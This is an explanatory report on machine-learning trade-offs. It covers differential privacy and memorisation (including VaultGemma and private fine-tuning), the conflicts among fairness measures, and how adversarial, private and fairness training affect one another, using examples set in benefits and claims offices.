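memorisation = Pr[correct label, trained with the example] − Pr[correct label, trained without it]

If a model labels a picture of a bird correctly 90% of the time when trained on that picture and 20% of the time otherwise, the picture's memorisation value is 0.7. Feldman suggests treating any example with a value above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, as memorised.

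Not memorising training examples can reduce accuracy substantially. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible types, whose frequencies fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. With ten equally common labels, a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than the best possible learner, which errs about 15% of the time.

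The theorem applies to labels in classification, not free text, and assumes that the model cannot work out a rare example's label from the other examples. It has some experimental support. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) confirmed the theory on images and that later work confirmed it on language.

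Differential privacy with a small ε prevents this kind of memorisation. The limit that keeps a claimant's illness private also applies to an obscure rule about seasonal workers, because the training procedure cannot distinguish a secret from a useful rare fact. Early results that Feldman cites are consistent with this. Private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on the more varied photographs of house numbers. The loss also tends to be greater for groups with few examples in the training data.

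### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a privacy budget of at most ε = 2, with δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which the developers made by splitting long documents and packing short ones together. They trained the model on the same mixture of text that Google had used for its earlier Gemma 2 models, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles.

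To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none that the test could detect. The test would miss a fact restated in different words, though the formal guarantee still covers any fact confined to one sequence.

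On standard benchmarks, the private model performs roughly like GPT-2 XL, a larger model from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |

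The gap between the private model and Gemma 3 is largest on TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts, and smallest on questions about everyday social situations. We would expect this pattern from Feldman's argument. But privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and was trained on different data.

### How much data and computing privacy requires

Developers usually improve a weak model by making it bigger, but private training leaves less room for this. McKenna and colleagues trained models of between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise and with none. They predicted the final loss from the size of the model, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise left after dividing by the batch size. Doubling the batch halves this ratio if the noise multiplier stays the same. But a larger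 batch also contains any given record more often, which uses up more of the privacy budget, and it takes more computing:

computing ≈ 6 × parameters × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × steps

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer who uses the big batches needed for private training must train a smaller model or take fewer steps. For 10²² arithmetic operations, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. VaultGemma's batches averaged 517,989 sequences over 100,000 steps, which comes to about 53,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation without privacy is 20.

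Beyond a certain point, extra computing does little to improve accuracy without more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the predicted loss hardly improves after 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. To make the best use of a billion parameters, the study suggests data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

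These laws come from small models trained for a different task than a chatbot's, and the study estimated the effect of large batches mostly by calculation. But the VaultGemma Team adapted them for its own model, and the final loss came within 1% of the prediction. A benefits agency will never have a billion claimants, so it would have to start from a model that somebody else has trained and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on the agency's own files.

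### Private training and false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private fine-tuning also affects accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model whose training data end in 2020, on Wikipedia articles written later, 124 on AI and 231 on science. They mixed in 20,000 other articles because private training needs large batches. The model then had to write an article from its title alone. Another language model split the result into separate claims and checked each against the real article. The scores below are the average shares of claims that the article supported.

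| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Base model | 32.9% | 52.1% |

On the AI articles, the model trained with ε = 8 did no better than the base model, which had never seen them. The base model may be too high a baseline, since a version fine-tuned without privacy on other Wikipedia articles scored only 30.3%. Private training probably did teach the model something about the new topics, but much less than ordinary training did. These losses occurred at privacy budgets that already provide only weak formal protection.

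On the science articles, both private models scored significantly lower than the non-private one. On the AI articles, the drop was significant at ε = 8. At ε = 16, it was significant when the researchers counted every generated text separately (p = 0.009), but not when they compared the worst text on each topic (p = 0.079). Texts on the same topic are not really independent, so the second result deserves more weight. The 1.3-point difference between the ε = 8 model and the base model may be due to chance. The non-private model also trained with much smaller batches and for fewer passes through the data, so noise and clipping may not explain the whole difference between it and the private models.

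The private model also did worse in human ratings. Five computer science students checked claims from 30 AI articles, comparing the non-private model with the one at ε = 16. Where both models had automatic scores of at least 50%, the raters judged 51% of the non-private model's claims true, against 43% of the private model's. They found support in the source for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. In the lower-scoring articles, the share of claims judged true was about the same for both models (18% and 17%), but the source supported only 9% of the private model's claims, against 19% of the non-private model's. The two models' rated articles had broadly similar automatic scores, so those scores may understate the harm.

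The private models sometimes invented answers about topics they had failed to learn. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both private models described a shooter video game, and they repeated this over several attempts. The non-private model correctly described it as a model but invented a use for it in chemistry. Private fine-tuning made almost no difference on older topics that GPT-J already knew.

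Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to flatter output distributions. They counted how many of the likeliest next tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.92, the count is one; if its best four have 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the count is four. Private models had higher counts, especially under the stricter privacy budget. On familiar topics the likeliest tokens stayed largely the same, so the extra spread did little harm. On new topics the ranking changed more, and wrong answers could move up. Fluency tests can miss these errors, because the private models often wrote text with lower perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable the wording is, while getting more facts wrong.

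VaultGemma has a similar weakness. On the same AI articles, it scored 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2 XL. On the science articles, it scored 39.5%, almost the same as GPT-2 XL's 39.1%, even though VaultGemma was probably trained on these articles and GPT-2 XL predates them all.

To see how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it, the researchers invented facts about fictional countries and trained the much smaller GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all, and at ε = 13 or below, 60 per pass was not enough. An untrained copy of GPT-2 learned nothing at any budget stricter than ε = 1,311. These thresholds should not be applied to large models, because the experiment used batches of only 64 examples, which left far more noise in each step than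 VaultGemma's batches of half a million. But large models trained with noise probably also need more repetition to learn a fact, which is a problem for a claims office, where the rule that decides an unusual case may appear in only a handful of files.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Repetition makes a fact easier to learn, but it also weakens the protection. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's shorter account of the model, explains that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. This helps it learn the boiling point of water, but can also expose an illness that a claimant mentions in a form, a letter, an interview and an appeal. Across those four records, the factor of 7.4 compounds to about 3,000. Exact copies have the same effect, because the guarantee treats each copy as a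 separate unit, and Google's training mixture could include a document up to seven times.

The remedy is to make the person the unit of protection, so that the limit covers everything one claimant has contributed. Sinha and McKenna recommend this wherever the data can be matched to users. It is more demanding because the procedure must restrict the combined influence of all of a person's records. The protection is also imperfect when people appear in each other's files, as a sick parent or an accused colleague might.

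An agency that fine-tunes a model with differential privacy protects only the files it used for fine-tuning. The model still contains whatever it memorised earlier, and the VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The guarantee also doesn't cover uploaded documents, records that an agent retrieves or notes that an assistant stores from earlier conversations. The model can repeat any of these word for word, however small ε was. Researchers have developed private ways of answering from retrieved documents, but Ramesh and colleagues report that the guarantee is hard to maintain over many queries and that one such method also increased hallucination.

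A buyer therefore needs to know ε, δ, the protected unit and which stages of training the guarantee covers. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, because vendors' promises are hard to compare without standards. It gives the example of a vendor who says its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

### Removing duplicates

Deleting repeated text before training is a precaution that sacrifices much less accuracy. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) reviews earlier experiments showing that models are more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it appears in their training data. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, removing duplicates has become standard practice, and it reduces verbatim memorisation while often making models better at their tasks.

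But removing duplicates does little to protect a record that was already unique. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a membership inference attack that uses a model's internal calculations, and removing duplicates only marginally reduced its success on two collections of text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), the researchers deleted groups of closely similar texts and fine-tuned a model again. Individual records remained detectable and may have become easier to detect, with the score rising from 0.90 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. Less similar texts survived the deletion. When the training data included one of these texts but not the record it resembled, the attack wrongly identified that record as training data in 92% to 99% of cases, so an auditor could accuse a developer of using a file that it never had.

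Other methods that sacrifice little accuracy include dropout and stopping training early. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which none of these gave a formal guarantee against memorisation. Only differential privacy did, and it made the model less useful.

An agency can remove duplicates to deal with repeated text and use differential privacy to deal with rare records. If it deletes the extra copies of a claimant's letter before training with differential privacy, the limit for a single record applies to the letter again. But an adjudicator's summary of the letter in different words would probably survive the deletion and count as a separate record.

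## When does fairness conflict with accuracy, or with itself?

Common measures of fairness conflict with one another when a system makes mistakes and the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in another, and no change of method can prevent this. Fairness conflicts with accuracy less regularly. In some public programmes, researchers reduced large disparities with almost no loss of accuracy, while in other tests, making systems fairer lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Generated text often contains no decision, so the usual fairness measures cannot be applied to it.

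### Four measures

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that screens CVs for an employer. Two groups of 100 people apply, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. These shares, called base rates, may differ because of past discrimination. If the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group, it recommends 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people from group A, and 16 qualified and 8 unqualified people from group B.

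Each of the four common measures requires one probability to be the same in both groups. In the table, R means the tool recommends an applicant, and Q means the applicant is qualified.

| Measure | Probability that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(R) | 45/100 = 45% | 24/100 = 24% |
| Equal opportunity | P(R given Q) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Equal false positive rates | P(R given not Q) | 5/50 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |
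| Predictive parity | P(Q given R) | 40/45 = 89% | 16/24 = 67% |

Group membership doesn't change a qualified applicant's chance of being recommended, or an unqualified applicant's. But an employer who finds that a third of the people recommended from group B are unqualified has a reason to trust the tool's advice less for all of them, including the 16 who are qualified.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) suggest choosing a fairness measure according to how the decision affects people. If the decision offers help, the main worry is missing people who need it, so equal opportunity is a natural choice. If it imposes a penalty, such as refusing bail, false positives matter more.

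### Why the measures can't all hold

The gap between 89% and 67% follows from the base rates. If p is a group's base rate, then

right recommendations / wrong recommendations = p / (1 − p) × P(R given Q) / P(R given not Q)

For group A, the ratio of right to wrong recommendations is 50/50 × 80/10 = 8, or eight right recommendations for every wrong one. For group B, it is 20/80 × 80/10 = 2. The tool recommends 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p / (1 − p).

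The employer could make recommendations equally reliable for both groups by recommending 2 unqualified people from group B instead of 8. Then 16 of the 18 recommendations from group B would be right, which is 89%. But an unqualified applicant from group A would have a 10% chance of being recommended, compared with 2.5% for one from group B.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used an equivalent equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had correctly found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended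 within two years. Given these rates, equally reliable ratings meant that the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate had to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

The equation holds for whatever outcomes the data record, even if the record is biased. Singh and Castillo (2026) point out in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that COMPAS relies on new arrests. Arrest rates often differ between groups for reasons other than how much crime their members commit.

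The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. For yes-or-no recommendations, it also disappears if the tool never recommends an unqualified person, since every recommendation is then right. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a stricter result for scores that estimate a probability. They required calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group are qualified. They also required qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people likewise.

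A short calculation shows why these conditions clash. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

For group A, this gives y = 1 − x, and for group B, y = (1 − x) / 4. Both can hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore find only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, whether a program or a person assigns the scores. Perfect prediction would still not achieve demographic parity, because a perfect tool would recommend 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

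Exact equality may be unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, note that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They found that, with a small tolerance, many combinations of error rates nearly satisfy equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Better prediction also helps. If the CV tool recommended 95% of qualified and 1% of unqualified applicants, its recommendations would be right 99% of the time in group A and 96% in group B, a gap of 3 points instead of 22.

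Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a general formula for this effect. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They add up the miscalibration within groups and the differences in average score among qualified and among unqualified people, with weights for how many people each affects:

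total unfairness = mean squared error × (A's share of the qualified − A's share of the unqualified)

Group A has 50 of the 70 qualified applicants and 50 of the 130 unqualified ones, so the bracket equals 0.33. Treating the original tool's recommendations as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.115 and a total of 0.038. The better tool reduces the total to 0.008. If a developer reduces one form of unfairness without improving accuracy, the others must offset the reduction. But a small total does not prove that a system is fair, because unfairness against one group can cancel out unfairness against the other.

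### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Demographic parity limits accuracy when base rates differ. To achieve it, even an employer who knew exactly who was qualified would have to make at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants. For instance, recommending 30 people from each group leaves out 20 qualified people in group A and includes 10 unqualified people in group B. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, assuming the employer's standard of "qualified" is sound.

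Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that some trade-off exists before anyone imposes a fairness constraint. Suppose that even the best possible rule makes mistakes on 20% of one group and 5% of another of the same size, or 12.5% overall. Nobody can lower the 20%, so the only way to equalise the error rates is to raise the 5%, which brings the overall rate to at least 20%. In general, if r is the second group's error rate divided by that of the harder group, and r is at most 1,

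overall error rate ≥ r × lowest possible error rate in the harder group

The theorem covers any non-negative loss, not just classification errors. At equal rates, the limit is exact in this example. At the original ratio of one quarter, it is only 5%, far below the actual 12.5%, so it is of little use for judging moderate reductions in disparity. Equalizing the rates this way also doesn't help the harder group, whose members are misjudged as often as before.

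Than also argues that training on limited data creates disparities even where a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. The theorem behind this claim is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the expected ratio between the groups' costs is at least 1/4 in the worst case. That bound does not rule out a ratio of 1, which would mean perfect equality. A further theorem covers models too simple to represent one group's patterns. It is similar to the main theorem, except that a better model could remove the obstacle. Than leaves open how severe these limits are in real applications.

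Rodolfa and colleagues looked for such losses in practice and found almost none. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of rented housing in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in the state of San Salvador, El Salvador
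- advice for 1,000 teachers' appeals on a crowdfunding site (a hypothetical programme based on public data)

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that had the predicted problem, and fairness as equal opportunity. Before any correction, the outreach model identified white people in need about 50% more often than non-white people in need, and the disparity in the school programme reached 250%. The researchers then set a separate score threshold for each group, choosing thresholds that equalised the groups on one period's data and testing them on a later period. Disparities fell substantially, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes.

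Short lists help to explain this result. Suppose an agency has 100 places and moves ten of them from group A to group B. If the last ten people selected from group A each had a 60% chance of needing help, and the next ten in group B each have a 55% chance, the agency expects to make 0.5 fewer correct choices out of 100. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme selects many more people, or where the data predict need much less well for one group. Their method also equalised only one measure. If base rates differ between groups, false positive rates or the proportion of selections that are correct must still differ.

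Accuracy fell much more in other tests. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted models after training to bring them closer to demographic parity. In the FairGround evaluation, this reduced disparity by 96% to 97% for three types of model. Two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, but the third lost only one. On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points. These figures partly reflect a change in the adjusted models' objective, but they show that the same reduction in disparity can lower accuracy by very different amounts on the same task.

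A developer can sometimes avoid the trade-off by training several models and picking the fairest of the accurate ones. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025) repeatedly retrained models on lending, employment and mortgage data, varying only the random choices in training. The gap between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. In most cases, the model with the smallest gap was nearly as accurate as the best one. The main exception was one type of mortgage model, for which choosing the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about five points. After about 60 attempts, each new model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point.

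The gains may be smaller in a bank, because Hays and colleagues used samples of only 3,000 records and expect models trained on more data to vary less. Even so, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer can almost always find a model that is as accurate as its first one and less discriminatory, though not necessarily the least discriminatory model possible.

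Singh and Castillo searched in this way for a replacement for RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons. They trained simple scoring models on more than 10,000 releases and, among those within 1% of the best, looked for the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. On people released in 2019, the largest gap between any two groups was about 5 points. But on the same people, their ordinary scoring models had gaps of only 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 in false negatives. A more complex model that an outside audit had recommended had a gap of 11.4 points in false positives. Most of the improvement over that model therefore came from using a simpler one, not from the search for fairness.

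When many models are equally good, a person's result can also depend on which one the developer happens to choose. In the Catalan study, all 78 candidate models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. For the rest, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Under this policy, 71.2% of predictions were correct, compared with 63.6% for the audit's preferred model, but it missed 31% of those who reoffended, compared with 12% for the preferred model.

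These findings are compatible. Than's main theorem concerns the best possible rule, which cannot become more accurate for anyone. Most real models fall short of it, and some disparities come from arbitrary choices in training or from a shared threshold that suits one group better. Removing those disparities may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites cases where developers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting bias in their existing data. A conflict becomes unavoidable only when no such improvements remain. Demographic parity usually conflicts with accuracy sooner than equal opportunity does, because it requires equal selection rates even where base rates differ.

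Somebody then has to decide how much accuracy to give up. A draft European standard on bias would leave the choice of measure to the provider, who must justify it. The public has no single preference either. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States to choose between systems, such as a hiring system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct and one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. Their preferences depended heavily on whether the system dealt with hiring, prison sentences, mortgages or medical insurance. Participants also regarded unfair results as a kind of inaccuracy, whereas the formulas measure fairness and accuracy separately.

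### Fairness in open-ended text

All the measures in the table need a decision, a correct label and a known list of groups. The Colorado assistant for unemployment claims drafts questions, so there is no single decision to count. Someone could count the questions each claimant receives, but one accusatory question may be worse than five neutral ones. There is also no reliable label for which questions adjudicators should have asked, since past files show only what they did ask. A claimant's writing may also reveal a religion, a disability or a first language that nobody included in the list of groups.

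Testers often avoid these difficulties by changing only the group named in a prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 of them treated any difference between groups as a fault. But the correct answer to some questions depends on the group. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not to women.

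Wang and colleagues built eight tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. Four tests cover facts about religion, occupations, US discrimination law and asylum. The other four require value judgments, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. In one legal question, a clothing shop that bans headwear at work may refuse to allow a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.

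The tests produce two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none is justified)

If a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction between groups, its difference awareness is 0.60. If it also wrongly favours one group in 200 questions that don't require a distinction, its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero for difference awareness. Random guessing gives one third on both measures.

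The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests, but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The researchers then tried four standard debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. One asked the model to avoid bias and stereotypes, and another warned that considering any protected characteristic is illegal. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most sharply on questions about values. The exception was the asylum test, possibly because the prompts discouraged models from denying asylum to both groups. The prompts also made models less factually accurate. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice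 differences improved difference awareness but led models to draw more unjustified distinctions.

These results come from models that are two years old, and multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model writes. The legal test also rests on only 66 distinct situations, reworded many times. People who reject affirmative action, for instance, would dispute some of the answers the values tests count as correct. The factual tests are harder to dismiss, because a debiasing prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An instruction to ignore religion could have the same effect in a claims office. If a claimant lost a job for wearing a hijab, the adjudicator needs to ask whether the employer considered an accommodation, but that question would make little sense if the claimant had worn a baseball cap.

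## Can robustness, privacy and fairness be guaranteed together?

Current methods cannot guarantee robustness, privacy and fairness together in a large generative model. In classifiers, the standard training method for any one of the three tends to weaken the other two. Researchers have proved that some strict combinations are impossible. A developer can avoid the strictest limits by accepting a small difference between groups and a small chance of failure.

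### Overfitting and memorisation

A defence against one risk can leave a model more exposed to another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed these side effects for seven defences and eight risks. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain them. A model overfits if it does better on its training data than on new data, which they measure as

generalisation error = accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data

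Memorisation concerns a single record. The researchers measure it as Feldman does, by how much training on the record raises the model's chance of labelling it correctly. Overfitting and memorisation can occur separately. In a small demonstration, a network overfitted without memorising when the researchers added noise only to the test data. It memorised without overfitting when they moved the two classes of training data close together but left the test data well separated. They expect real models to do both.

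For the three training methods that matter most here, the survey finds the same pattern:

| Training method | Altered inputs fool the model | Outsiders can detect training records | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | less easily | more easily | wider |
| Differential privacy | more easily | less easily | wider |
| Fairness training | more easily | more easily | narrower |

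Each method for robustness, privacy or fairness improves the property it was designed for and makes the other two worse, with some exceptions. With some settings, privacy-preserving training has made models more robust to altered inputs. But it can also make a model seem robust when it isn't, because it disrupts the gradients that many attacks rely on. Attacks that don't use gradients still succeed.

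To explain an entry in this table, Duddu and colleagues look for factors that connect a defence to a risk, such as model size, the amount of training data, and how differently the model behaves on training records and on other records. For each factor, they note whether it rises or falls as the defence becomes more effective, and whether the risk rises or falls as the factor increases. If the two directions match, the defence should increase the risk. For example, adversarial training makes a network fit altered versions of its training examples, which increases the difference between its behaviour on training records and on other records. Membership inference becomes easier as that difference grows, so adversarial training should make it easier, and this is what happens.

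However, six factors connect adversarial training to this risk, and four of them suggest that it lowers the risk. For instance, adversarial training moves the boundary between classes away from most training records, and records far from the boundary are harder to detect. The framework gives the right answer only because its users may decide which factor dominates, and for inference attacks Duddu and colleagues choose the difference in behaviour. This makes the framework better at organising known results than at predicting new ones. They did test predictions about two pairs of defence and risk that nobody had studied, and both predictions held. One was that fairness training makes it harder to reconstruct a person's data from a model's output. But they picked those two pairs because they already had the code.

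### Adversarial training and membership inference

A simple attack shows how overfitting exposes training data. Suppose that someone has a photograph and its correct label, and wants to know whether a classifier was trained on it. They guess "yes" whenever the classifier labels the photograph correctly. If half the photographs they test are training images, then

share of correct guesses = ½ + ½ × generalisation error

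An attacker can guess whether an image was in a network's training set by checking whether the network labels it correctly. For an ordinary network that labels all its training images and 95.2% of new ones correctly, 52.4% of these guesses are right, barely better than chance. For the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues, which has a generalisation error of 16.3 points, 58.2% are right. The attacker can do better by altering each image first and checking whether the network still labels it correctly. Under this attack, that network's generalisation error was about 50 points, so about 75% of the guesses would be right. Robustness that a network has learned only for its training images therefore reveals which images it was trained on.

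These percentages are arithmetic, but Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) also found in experiments that adversarial training increased the privacy risk. The usual reply is that the increase comes from overfitting, which developers can reduce. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that more training data reduces overfitting in adversarially trained models and, with it, the success of membership inference. But adversarial training needs large networks, which increase both because they memorise more.

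*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) provides some support for this reply. It presents a software library for measuring how a defence against one risk affects others. On photographs of celebrities, membership inference failed against a well-trained network, so the researchers deliberately overfitted one until it scored 94.2% on training images and 76.8% on new ones. Even then, the attack was right only 60.7% of the time. When allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the other images, it found only 2.7% of the training images.

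Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex from the model's output. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose slightly, from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one strength of adversarial training, but only to 67.8% at a higher strength, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. The measurements for race were uncertain by several points, and the networks trained on faces never became very robust, so the researchers draw no conclusion about whether adversarial training affects this risk.

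### Private training and small groups

Private training clips each record's gradient to limit its influence and adds noise, and both steps hurt small groups more. The noise that hides rare facts also hides patterns particular to a small group. If a batch of 1,000 claim files contains 10 from a small community, a noise multiplier of 4 typically produces noise equal to 0.4% of the majority's maximum influence but 40% of the community's. A model also fits unusual records badly at first, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them most.

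Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) showed this effect in neural networks, where private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented classes. Duddu and colleagues report that a smaller ε widens the disparity. They also cite evidence that records from rare classes get weaker protection in practice, even though the formal guarantee is the same for everyone, so people in small groups can fare worse on both accuracy and privacy.

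The effect does not appear in every measure of fairness. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, reprints results from Pannekoek and Spigler, who trained neural networks on US census records with and without a privacy budget of ε = 0.1:

| Training | Accuracy | Gap between groups' selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither private nor fair | 84.1% | 13.1 points |
| Private only | 84.0% | 13.6 points |
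| Fair only | 79.3% | 5.7 points |
| Private and fair | 83.0% | 4.8 points |

Watson concludes that privacy made the model less fair and that combining privacy with fairness reduced accuracy the most. The table supports neither claim for these networks. Privacy changed the gap by half a point, and the network with both properties was more accurate than the one that was only fair, although the accuracy of the fair-only network varied by 3.5 points. Simpler models fared worse. Privacy reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 83.8% to 62.6%, with very large variation. This experiment does not contradict the one by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, because selection rates can be equal even when a model makes many more mistakes in the smaller group.

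There is also a proof that the effect of privacy on fairness is limited in classification. For n records and a model with p parameters, the difference in fairness between a private model and the best non-private one shrinks in proportion to

√p / n

This covers the usual measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. For 10,000 records, the expression equals 0.001 with 100 parameters, 0.1 with a million and about 3 with a billion. The exact values mean little because the expression leaves out constants, but a gap between two rates can never exceed 1. The proof is therefore reassuring for a small scoring model but probably gives no useful guarantee for a large language model fine-tuned on an agency's files.

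Conversely, fairness training can reduce privacy, as it did in experiments cited by *How unfair is private learning?* (2022). To equalise error rates, a model may have to memorise some records from a minority, which makes those records easier to detect. However, a model that satisfies demographic parity treats groups so similarly that an attacker has more trouble inferring which group a person belongs to.

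### Adversarial training and unequal classes

Adversarial training can turn a small difference between classes into a large one. Suppose that a system must separate two kinds of case, A and B, by a single number. The A cases average −2, with a standard deviation of 1. The B cases average 2 and vary twice as much. The system chooses one cut-off and treats everything above it as B. If both kinds are equally common, the cut-off with the fewest mistakes is −0.34. If an attacker can shift every number by 1 towards the other class, the best cut-off under attack is 0.24. The error rates are as follows:

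| Cut-off | Inputs | Errors on A | Errors on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary training) | unaltered | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| −0.34 (ordinary training) | attacked | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| 0.24 (adversarial training) | unaltered | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.24 (adversarial training) | attacked | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The A cases lie close together, so an attack pushes many of them past the old cut-off. Moving the cut-off towards B prevents more errors on A than it adds on B. Under attack, the average error falls by about two points, but the gap between the classes grows from almost nothing to 24 points. The gap on unaltered inputs more than doubles.

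Real networks behave similarly. According to Duddu and colleagues, adversarial training makes accuracy less even across classes, and training against stronger attacks increases the disparity. Changing the amount of data, the size of the network or its design made no difference in the experiments they review, so this problem, unlike the privacy risk, may not go away with more data. Unequal accuracy for cats and dogs harms nobody, but it becomes unfair if the harder class consists mostly of one group of people. In a claims office, B might be valid claims from people who write in a second language and describe similar events in very different ways.

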